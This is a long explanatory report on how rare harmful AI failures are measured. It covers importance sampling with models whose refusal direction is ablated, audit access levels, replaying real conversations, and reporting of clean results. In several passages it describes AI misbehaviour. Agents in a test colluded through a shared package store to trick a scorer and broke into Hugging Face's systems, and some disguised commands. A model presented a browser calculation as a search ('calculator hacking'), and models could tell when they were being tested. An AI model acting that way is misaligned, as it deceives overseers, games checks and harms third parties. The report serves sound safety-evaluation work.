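Each *x* is a response from the altered model, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the grader labels it harmful and 0 if not. The response's weight is *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is its probability under the original model and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the altered one. A harmful response that the altered model is 5,000 times as likely to write as the original counts as one five-thousandth of a failure.

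For example, suppose only one of a model's possible answers to a prompt is harmful. The original model gives that answer with a probability of one in 10,000, and the altered model gives it half the time. Each harmful response from the altered model therefore gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 240 of 500 responses from the altered model are harmful, the estimated probability of harm in the original model is 240 × 0.0002/500, or about one in 10,400. A tester who took 500 responses from the original model instead would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no failures.

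In this ideal case, 500 responses from the altered model give as precise an estimate as 5 million from the original. With a real model, harmful responses take many forms with very different weights, so the estimate is much less precise.

Angell and colleagues made their altered models in four steps.

1. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The difference between the two averages gave a "refusal direction".

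2. They removed part of that direction from the activations while the model was writing. Removing more of it produced more harmful responses, but also made the altered model less like the original.

3. They brought the altered model closer to the original in two ways. At each token, they could mix the probabilities from both models. They could also let the altered model write only the first few tokens and have the original finish the response. From that point on, both probabilities are the same and the weight stops changing.

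4. They chose the settings using trial samples from a tenth of the requests. The ideal altered model would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original produces them. Nobody can build that model directly, so they looked for the settings that came closest.

They then compared estimates from 1,000 responses per request from the altered model with estimates from 10,000 from the original, and the two generally agreed. This test used the same five small models and 313 requests as their repeated-sampling experiment. They report matching plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, which they tested with 20 questions each on two of the models. Its advantage over plain sampling was largest when the behaviour was rare.

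The comparison is less convincing for the rarest failures, which 10,000 plain responses can easily miss. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which plain sampling found no failures, so they could not confirm estimates far below one in 10,000, such as their estimate of five in a trillion for Phi-4.

As a further check, they took 100 requests and sent the original wording and the rewording with the highest estimated risk to the unaltered model 100 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11 percent of the originals and 61 percent of the rewordings, compared with 5 and 31 percent for Phi-4 and 17 and 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The estimates were therefore good at picking out risky wordings, even if the exact values are uncertain.

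### When the altered model fails in a different way

Importance sampling can badly mislead if the altered model rarely produces the failures that are most common in the original. Suppose a model sometimes gives dangerous instructions as a list and sometimes hides them in a story:

| Form of the harmful answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.0002 |
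| Story | 9 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 |

The true elicitation probability is one in 1,000. There is a 95 percent chance that 500 responses from the altered model will contain no stories, in which case the tester will report about one in 10,000, which is ten times too low. If one story does appear, its weight of 9 raises the estimate to about one in 55, which is 18 times too high. The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, but almost every one is far off. The tester would also get little warning of the error, because the roughly 250 harmful lists all have the same weight, which makes the result look precise.

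Mixing in the original model limits the weights. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, no token can increase the weight by more than a factor of two. Over a response of 200 tokens, the limit is 2²⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful. If the altered model writes only the first five tokens, the limit is 2⁵, or 32.

This limit also makes importance sampling a poor way to get an upper bound when a test finds no failures. If no weight can exceed 32 and 500 responses from the altered model include no failures, the upper bound on the original model's elicitation probability is 32 × 3/500, or 19 percent. With 500 failure-free responses from the original model, it would be 0.6 percent. Finding no failures in a model with weakened safety training may still be reassuring, but only if the weakening would have brought out the failures in question. The method is most useful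 when the altered model does fail, because the tester can then estimate a probability too small to measure by counting.

### Why ordinary API customers can't use it

Importance sampling requires an altered model and the probability of each response under both the altered and original models. Angell and colleagues changed the activations, so they needed the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets). They mention other ways to make an unsafe version, including a different prompt or further training. An API customer can write a different system prompt, but calculating the statistical weights would require the probability of each resulting response under the original prompt. The API requests described above return probabilities only for text the model generates in reply.

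Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions of the method might need only prefilling and token probabilities. A developer could perhaps limit access further by offering a service that takes a prompt and a response and returns only the probability of that response. The tester would never see the weights or activations. The probability would have to cover any hidden reasoning, since the method treats the reasoning and the answer as one piece of text.

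Long conversations and agent runs would be harder to test even with full access. The weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of all the model's turns, and the tester also needs a program to play the user. If the weight of each step could vary by a factor of two, the weight of a 20-step run could vary by a factor of about a million. A few runs would then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations, but tested neither.

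### Earlier work on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a different source of rarity, the random choice of input. They asked how often a random input would make a model output one particular token when the model always chose its most likely token. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and the models were tiny, with one, two or four layers.

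The researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind through each model to measure how often each token appeared. They then picked tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and tried to estimate those rates with only 65,536 runs of the model. Plain sampling with that many runs would usually have missed any given one of these tokens.

Two of their methods used importance sampling on the inputs, searching for strings that made the target token more likely and then correcting the estimate for that search. Another method, which needed no examples of the rare output, recorded the model's activations for random inputs and split each set into a part that favoured the target token and a part that didn't. It then combined parts from different inputs to make about 4.3 billion artificial cases and counted how many would produce the token. Both kinds of method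 beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

However, searching for inputs can fail completely. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output. Importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero, even though the outputs behave like random numbers and the probability of any one of them is easy to work out. A search would also fail on a model that misbehaves only when it reads a secret phrase, and that model's failure rate would be harder to calculate.

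Zero estimates were also common in the experiments. Wu and Hilton corrected them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* criticises this correction because a real tester would not know those probabilities. The paper also finds that the recombination method tends to overestimate rare events because it treats the two parts of the activations as independent. In the paper's tests on small models, a new method that works with the activations was often more accurate, but recombination could do better when underestimates were penalised much more than overestimates. A tester might well prefer recombination, therefore, if a failure would be catastrophic.

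These experiments are very different from testing a commercial model. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one specific token could filter it out. The harms that matter usually involve long responses or actions in the world.

### How much access is worth in queries

Developers are often reluctant to give outsiders deeper access, so auditors would benefit from knowing whether extra queries could replace it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, propose a way to measure this. They train a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit using whatever the auditor can see. They vary the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represents computing power. They run each combination 64 times and draw curves through the combinations that work equally well. If a curve connects a combination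 with little access and many queries to one with more access and fewer queries, the auditor can substitute queries for access, or the reverse.

They applied this to three audits. One estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Another tested for manipulated answers, where a developer secretly reports the model's response to a different input. The last tested for lies by language models. For manipulation and lies, the score in the table is the chance that the probe scores a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

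| Audit | Models | Queries | Gain from more queries | Gain from more access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | None with predictions alone; with more access, gains up to about 100 queries | Average score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
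| Lies | 4 open language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | Score rises by about 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | First internal layer adds 0.13 |

Queries could largely replace deeper access for estimating the fairness gap, which depends only on the model's outputs. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave an accurate estimate. But an auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions detected manipulated answers no better than chance, however many queries they made, because the false answer was one the model could plausibly have given.

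The results for lies were in between. On average, 3,000 transcripts without internal layers gave a score of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with one internal layer. Using 3,000 transcripts with one internal layer gave 0.98. For Mistral's model, though, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

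None of the three audits concerns rare failures. Half of the examples used to train the manipulation probe were manipulated, and the lie probe was trained on transcripts already labelled as lies or honest answers. A tester trying to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000 may have no examples of the failure to train on. Even a high-scoring probe could flag far more harmless responses than real failures, as a grader can.

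The number of queries that deeper access saves in tests for rare failures has therefore not yet been measured. The closest available figure is from Angell and colleagues, who report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it comes from small models and single requests. It also applies to estimating the probability of failures that do occur, not to lowering the upper bound on the failure rate after a test finds none. Goyal and colleagues' method could fill this gap, but someone with full access to a model would have to run it, with enough samples to know the true failure rates.

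### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Outsiders can get full access to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. They can run it on their own computers, without rate limits or the risk of losing an account, and use every method described here. Computing power is the only limit on the number of samples, but the results are about a different model from the closed one they want to test.

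Failure rates measured on one model don't carry over to another. Even among the small open models that Angell and colleagues tested, for example, the estimated chance of a harmful response to the question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million for Llama-3.1-8B, one in a million for Phi-4 and one in 5,000 for Qwen2.5-7B. A closed model may differ even more, since it may be much larger and have different safety training, and the commercial product may include filters that the open model lacks.

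The riskiest wording for one model is only sometimes the riskiest for another. Of 25 rewordings of that question, the same one was the most dangerous for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, but a different one was for Llama-3.1-8B. For another request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, each of the three models had a different worst rewording. These are only two examples, and no published study seems to have measured how well such rankings transfer from open models to closed ones. The value of deeper access may also vary between models. Goyal and colleagues found that their lie probes scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model, when given only the text of the replies, and they warn that access requirements set for one model may not suit another.

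A tester can try out the prompts, grader and sampling software on an open model, and these tools carry over best to the closed model. The tester can also use the open model to estimate roughly how correlated repeated responses to one prompt are. This helps in planning the sample, though the closed model may behave differently.

A stand-in can also help a tester decide which prompts to send to the closed model, without assuming the two models fail in the same way. Suppose an open model marks 1 percent of a large pool of prompts as risky, and the tester has 10,000 queries for the closed model. The tester sends 5,000 random prompts from the risky group and 5,000 from the rest. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester weights the risky group's failure rate by 1 percent and the other group's by 99 percent. This is importance sampling on the prompts, and it works with black-box access because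 the tester knows how often they chose each kind of prompt.

If the closed model fails on one in 1,000 of the risky 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest, its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who picks 10,000 prompts at random has a 9.5 percent chance of seeing a failure. Taking half from the risky prompts and half from the rest raises that chance to 99.3 percent. But if no failures appear, the split test gives a weaker upper bound on the overall failure rate, about one in 1,700 instead of one in 3,300, because only half the queries covered the other 99 percent of prompts. The stand-in makes failures easier to find if its ranking transfers to the closed model, but even a perfect ranking wouldn't let the tester assume that the remaining prompts are safe.

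## What developers and contracted evaluators can sample

A developer can use every method described so far on its own model, because it has the weights. It sets the rate limits, can't lose its account, and pays for computing instead of the list price. But the internal tests of rare failures published by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic used about a million responses or fewer, and an independent researcher could buy nearly that many short chats for $10,000. The developer's larger advantages are its records of what people ask and its ability to run many agents.

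| | Independent researcher | Contracted evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | List price, less any discount or credits | Depends on the agreement | Cost of running its own computers |
| Limit on queries | Rate limits and spending caps | Set by the developer | Computing capacity |
| Time | Until the developer changes or withdraws the model | Often about a week before release | Until the planned release, then as long as the model is in use |
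| Model internals | Rarely any | Often none | All |
| Model without safeguards | No | Under some agreements | Yes |
| Records of real use | Old public collections | Usually none | Yes, within its privacy rules |

### What a very large internal test would cost

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on fewer than 100,000 prompts at a time. Checking them at the scale of real use would take millions to billions of queries. Most of the team worked at Anthropic and were testing its models, but they still called this "prohibitively expensive".

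Whether that is still true depends on the model and the kind of trial. The table gives the late-2026 list price, without discounts, of a billion trials, using the same short chats and agent runs as before.

| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion short chats | $550,000 | $22 million |
| 1 billion agent runs | $125 million | $5 billion |

A developer presumably pays less than this. A large company could therefore afford a billion short chats with a small model, but not a billion agent runs with a strong one.

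Computing capacity also limits how many chats a developer can sample. To finish a billion chats in the week before a release, the developer would have to process about 1,650 a second, equal to roughly 6 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in 2025. Those computers could otherwise serve customers or train the next model.

Reading the grader's false alarms from a billion chats would also take 50,000 hours and cost $2.5 million, at the false-alarm rate, reading time and pay assumed earlier. That is several times the price of the chats with Haiku.

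After release, users supply the trials and the developer pays only for grading. A service with billions of responses a day could then measure very low failure rates, but only after the public has been exposed to the failures. Jones and colleagues suggest that the developer use their forecasts during this period, tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and estimating how much longer the service could run before the risk became too high.

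### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also use conversations with its current model to test the next one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI and described how in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026).

1. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software had removed identifying information, and kept each conversation up to that message.

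2. The new model wrote the next response.

3. An automated audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a set of graders counted the known kinds.

4. After the release, the same graders measured how often the new model misbehaved in real use, and the researchers compared the results with their forecasts.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases, between August 2025 and March 2026. The main test was a forecast for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. These ranged from made-up facts, which occurred in about one response in 310, to signs that the model thought it was being tested, which occurred in about one in 45,000.

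Most forecasts across the releases were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The forecasts were also not clearly better than reusing the previous model's failure rates, which did slightly better on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Replaying conversations helped more when a rate changed by at least half, and then gave the closer forecast for 8 of 11 kinds of misbehaviour.

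To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 re-answer messages from its own real traffic. Its failure rates differed from those in real use, so the test system caused some of the errors. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Over those few months, changes in what people asked apparently contributed less to the errors than differences between the test system and the product.

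An outsider has to assume how the test prompts relate to real use, but a developer with recent traffic can measure the difference.

Replaying real conversations also makes the test harder to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether each record came from a test or ordinary use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records from every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations, close to the 5.4 percent for real ones.

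The set of conversations excludes business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The researchers also replayed only one response per conversation, although early experiments with several turns had not improved the forecasts much.

Agents are harder to replay because a new model may take actions whose results nobody recorded. Letting it act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some network services. A third model, used to distinguish real sessions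 from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without these aids, the rate was 11.6 percent.

### How rare a failure the replay could detect

Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate above one in 35,000 (0.00286 percent). They checked this on about 700,000 real responses from the second and third weeks after release and found no new kind.

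By the rule of three, 700,000 clean trials would give an upper bound of one in 233,000. The threshold is higher because the researchers were looking for kinds of misbehaviour they had not yet defined. They assumed that the audit would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. For a 95 percent chance of at least ten appearances, the expected number has to be about 15.7, not 3. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once, which raises the expected number to 20. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives the threshold of one in 35,000.

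The same data can therefore rule out a lower rate for a known failure than for an unknown one. Even the higher threshold for unknown failures is valid only if the audit catches everything that appears ten times. The main evidence that it does is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that failure was fairly common.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is 9.5 percent. They suggest choosing riskier conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling, but leave it for future work.

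### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't normally get a developer's records, because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested public chats as a substitute. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed to make their chats public in 2023 and 2024, had five OpenAI models write new final responses, and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's private data.

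Rates predicted from the public conversations were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, and 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of 11. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on these conversations at roughly the rate seen in real use, although nobody had chosen them to elicit it. Replaying 100,000 short chats with Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $1,100 at batch prices, so an independent researcher can afford the same test.

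If no response showed a particular failure, the upper bound for WildChat would be about one in 33,000. A cautious tester could multiply this by the factor of 11 to allow for the difference from real use, which gives about one in 3,000. This adjustment is rough because the factor describes errors in predicted rates for OpenAI's own models. Nobody knows yet whether WildChat, a set of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, predicts failure rates for other companies' models as well.

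The method was much less accurate for agent failures, such as lying about tool use. For the six kinds of failure that the researchers considered most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains mostly short chats, and about two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages.

Outsiders usually also can't see the model's full reasoning, which the graders used to detect some kinds of deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour only rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

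Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers by sending each model 10,000 prompts through its API, a tenth of the number they had used for OpenAI's models in the main study. A developer testing a rival's model has the same black-box access as any other customer.

### What the published numbers can rule out

Developers' safety reports rarely give the figures needed to calculate a bound. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. That result is presumably the four flagged prompts out of 328 in the Claude 2 model card, which was among the nine. None of the disclosures gave the information needed to judge how closely the trials were related.

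The table compares that result and OpenAI's more recent tests with what an independent researcher can buy for $10,000 at Opus 5.5's prices. The bounds, except the one for Claude 2, show what each test could rule out if a given failure never appeared and the trials were independent.

| Test | Trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 model card | 328 prompts, 4 flagged | 1 in 36 |
| OpenAI, public chats replayed on one model | 100,000 responses | 1 in 33,000 |
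| OpenAI, employees' coding sessions | 120,000 sessions | 1 in 40,000 |
| OpenAI, real GPT-5.4 traffic | 700,000 responses | 1 in 233,000 |
| Independent researcher, short chats | 909,000 chats | 1 in 300,000 |
| Independent researcher, agent runs | 6,000 runs | 1 in 2,000 |

OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations don't appear as one test because they came from four different models.

The independent researcher can sample as many short chats as OpenAI but far fewer agent tasks. Running 120,000 agent tasks at the price assumed earlier would cost about $200,000.

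The comparison for short chats also overstates the outsider's sample, because its 909,000 prompts are unlikely to be as varied as real ones. OpenAI drew its responses from a service with hundreds of millions of users, so most of the responses probably went to different people with different questions. OpenAI's effective sample size should therefore be close to the full 700,000.

The table leaves out the cost of grading. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as its grader. Suppose a grader checks each response separately for 20 kinds of failure, using 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per check. Checking 700,000 responses would then cost about $196,000 at Opus 5.5's batch prices, compared with $7,700 for generating them as short chats. Checking for only one kind of failure would still cost $9,800. The developer's cheaper computing may therefore matter more for grading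 than for collecting responses.

### How much time and access contracted evaluators get

Contracted evaluators can test a model before its public release, but they have to work quickly. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Under the token limits of Anthropic's highest standard tier, a tester could collect about 20 million short chats with Opus 5.5 in a week, at a list price of about $440,000. The developer can also raise its contracted evaluators' limits.

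Evaluators' time is scarcer. Charnock and colleagues report that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build the software for agent tests or repeat failed runs. If preparing a test takes three working days, an evaluator with five days of access has two left to collect trials. Quadrupling the access to 20 days leaves 17 days for trials, more than eight times as many.

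Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice, the source of the 20-day guideline mentioned earlier, agree to give outside evaluators adequate resources and "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the code doesn't explain what these mean in practice. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations published in 2025, sets minimum operating conditions, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", which also leaves much to negotiation.

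Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make such agreements clearer, and believe they match the code's three phrases.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large rise in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

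Even black-box access can include things that ordinary customers don't get. Charnock and colleagues include a version of the model without safety training and the ability to turn the filters off. The version without safety training can supply known failures for checking the grader. Turning the filters off removes the question of how to count blocked requests. In the earlier example with 3,000 blocked requests, finding no failures in a test without filters would lower the upper bound on the model's failure rate from one in 97 to one in 100,000.

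None of the three access levels specifies a number of queries. An evaluator could have white-box access to a model and still be allowed too few agent runs to find a failure that occurs once in 10,000. The developer's sample sizes are listed only under "substantial" information, so an evaluator at AL1 might not learn how many trials supported the developer's safety claims. At that level, the developer may offer only a yes-or-no statement about its internal results. OpenAI once gave such a statement to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

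Taking more time can also make the results less accurate, because the developer may change the model considerably during the 20 days. The evaluators would then have tested a version that nobody will use.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a program through a specific weakness and retrieve a secret code. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way.

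OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, but they shared a store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

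This failure required many agents running at once, a way for them to communicate, and tasks they couldn't complete honestly. The developer created those conditions by accident. A tester running agents one at a time would not have seen the failure, however many runs they paid for. An independent researcher with $10,000 and carefully separated environments would have excluded the conditions it required.

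The runs were also far from independent. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, more than 90 percent joined in. For a failure like this, the whole experiment, with all its agents, counts as one trial. One experiment without the failure rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, and ruling out rates above 5 percent would take 59 such experiments.

Two of the investigators worked at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment from the company and looked into seven agreed questions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they write that they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues received more than a thousand complete transcripts and unusually high rate limits for analysing them.

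They could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues point out. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The transcripts could show what the agents did and what reasoning they wrote down. But somebody would have to run the experiment again to estimate how often the same conditions would lead to an attack, or to find out whether removing the impossible tasks would prevent one.

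METR has called for fuller investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reported that these could take weeks or months and would cover, among other things, whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Finding that out also requires new trials.

Internal records can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had disguised one command as another in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, although always on a small scale. A grader that relied on those records could miss a failure. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. They warn that it made mistakes, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by a model that had taken part in the attack.

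### The case against wider access

Developers have good reasons to be careful with access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. An evaluator who studies the filters may learn how to get past them, and that knowledge could leak. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also accidentally pass one developer's trade secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues add that supervising outside tests takes staff time and may delay a release.

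They think developers can probably manage these risks. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises or through a controlled interface that never gives them the weights. Temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements can limit leaks, and a single contact person can reduce the demands on other staff.

The security argument is strongest for model internals and models without safeguards, and weaker for extra queries to a product anyone can buy. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary API access to copy a model, extract its training data or find ways around its safeguards. But a named evaluator under contract seems less likely to do so than an anonymous customer with the same budget. A developer that refuses to share its weights can still allow the evaluator more queries.

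### Evaluators chosen by the developer

A contracted evaluator depends on the company it is testing. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

If a developer chooses which tests to publish, the published results can be misleading even when every evaluator does honest work. Suppose a model's failure rate is exactly at the limit, and the developer commissions five tests at 95 percent confidence but publishes only a clean one. There is a 23 percent chance that at least one test will come back clean. The public would need to know how many tests the developer commissioned, including those it didn't publish.

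Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard contract terms, to stop companies from looking for the most favourable auditor, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors would choose their own measures of safety instead of checking only the ones the company prefers.

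Developers can make their tests more credible by stating their predictions in advance. OpenAI's researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and scoring method for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, they improved the test system and revised the forecasts, but before looking at the results they would use to check them. They then found two errors, including a miscopied rate of made-up facts for the previous model (74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7) that had made their method look better. They corrected it and published the less favourable result. An outsider could compare the versions of the forecast, but only OpenAI could check the figures against the private conversations.

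### Embedded evaluators, audit laws and query quotas

One proposal is to place outside evaluators inside the company for longer periods. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to using such embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and more outside auditors with less access but greater independence. Embedded evaluators could in principle replay real traffic or repeat an experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, if the company let them use its models and computers. Outside auditors are better placed to check that the public product behaves as the company claims.

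Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of the whole company, with four levels of assurance. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier developers in general. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is the second level, where auditors get more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want automated monitoring between audits, which would help catch changes that make an earlier clean result out of date.

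According to Goyal and colleagues, recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union require audits or related assessments of some AI systems, and some proposed US federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies. But existing duties can be narrow. California's SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger a mandatory report.

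A right to audit a model doesn't guarantee enough trials. Goyal and colleagues argue that regulators and developers should consider the number of queries and computing power together with the depth of access.

An agreement could base its query quota on the failure rate the evaluator is meant to rule out. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous substances, with 95 percent confidence in all the results together, the evaluator would need about 590,000 trials per substance without a failure, or 11.2 million in total. That is about 560,000 a day over 20 business days. The agreement would also have to specify who pays for the trials, whether they are chats or agent runs, and how many days the evaluator will have to run them after preparing the test.

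## Reporting a clean result and judging someone else's

A reader who knows only that a test found no failures in 50,000 responses can't tell whether the result rules out failure rates above one in 16,000 or only those above one in 600. That depends on how similar the prompts were and how many failures the grader missed, so the tester has to publish both.

The best starting point is the template for reporting clean results in Kaur's July 2026 preprint. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, and readers can check most of it with a calculator, but the choice of fields in the template is a matter of judgement.

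### What the report should contain

Kaur's template has 22 fields, and a tester fills it in once for each model and each kind of harm. It has no fields for the model version and dates, the grader's errors, the stopping rule, blocked queries or the reason the test ended, although any of these can change what a clean result shows.

Other reporting standards cover most of what is missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers should publish about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, including the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human graders. CONSORT (2025), a checklist for randomised medical trials, includes the dates, the participants lost or excluded (with reasons), and why the trial ended.

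The table combines these lists. The example entries describe an invented test.

| What to report | In Kaur's template? | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Yes | Working instructions for making chlorine gas |
| Prompts | Partly | 2,000 requests drawn at random from a published pool, each in 25 wordings |
| System and dates | No | Dated model version, API, no system prompt, temperature 1, 3–7 August |
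| Trial | Yes | One response |
| Trials and failures | Yes | 50,000 and 0 |
| Responses per prompt | Yes | 1 |
| Correlation | Yes | 0.1 within each family of 25 wordings, estimated from an older model |
| Grader error | No | Caught 80 of 100 known failures; people read every flagged response |
| Upper bound | Yes | 1 in 16,700 before adjustment, about 1 in 3,900 after |
| Stopping rule | No | 50,000 trials, no failures allowed |
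| Blocked or lost queries | No | None blocked; 140 server errors, all sent again |
| What ended the test | No | Reached the planned number |

The most important entries are the definition of a trial, the numbers of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, the size of the prompt families and the grader's error rate. A reader can use these to work out a rough bound on the failure rate even if the tester got the statistics wrong. The system and test dates are nearly as important because they identify the model the bound applies to.

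Few testers could complete all of Kaur's template. Four of its fields depend on how often the test method succeeds against a model known to be unsafe and against an acceptable one. A fifth requires the distance between the test prompts and each kind of real use, including attacks. Kaur's claim that laboratories already hold all the data the template needs seems optimistic for these fields, given the difficulties described earlier. An outsider can leave them blank and say why. A plain upper bound from random prompts doesn't depend on them.

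Many published results lack even the easy entries. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders had filled in 16.6 percent of these fields and the developers none. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so readers could seldom check one report against another.

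Testers sometimes have good reason to withhold details, because a list of prompts that nearly worked could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the report.

### Grader errors and early endings

Some graders catch less than the 80 percent of harmful responses in the example. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four automatic graders with human labels on 596 responses. A program built for the task caught 97 percent of the harmful responses, while three small general-purpose language models caught 65, 17 and 6 percent. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), the grader caught 48 percent. Of the 76 failures it missed, 63 had an educational or explanatory framing, which a model might also use to present dangerous instructions.

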